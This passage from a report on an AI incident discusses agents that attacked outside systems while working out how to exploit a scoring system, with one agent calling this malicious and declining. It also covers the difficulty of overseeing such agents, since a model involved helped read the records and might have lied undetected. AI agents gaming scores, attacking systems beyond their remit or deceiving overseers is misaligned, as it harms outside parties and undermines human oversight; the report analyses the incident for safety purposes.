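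The agents' attack looks more like foresight used for a bad goal than a lack of foresight. Agents that couldn't anticipate the results of their actions would have struggled to sustain such an effort. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack as part of the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring system. At least one agent recognised the problem. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes it calling the activity malicious and declining to take part. Better predictions alone might have made the other agents better at the attack. A guardrail that enforced a separate rule against attacking outside systems could have helped, provided it recognised the attack and the agents couldn't get around it.

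The investigation shows what the agents did and what they wrote about it, but it can't establish how much harm each agent foresaw or why most of those involved carried on. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records, and they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. A record of the agents' behaviour also doesn't show which part of their training produced it. Before the investigation was published, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reported that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wanted inquiries into serious incidents to examine the agents' motives and how training and deployment had produced them.
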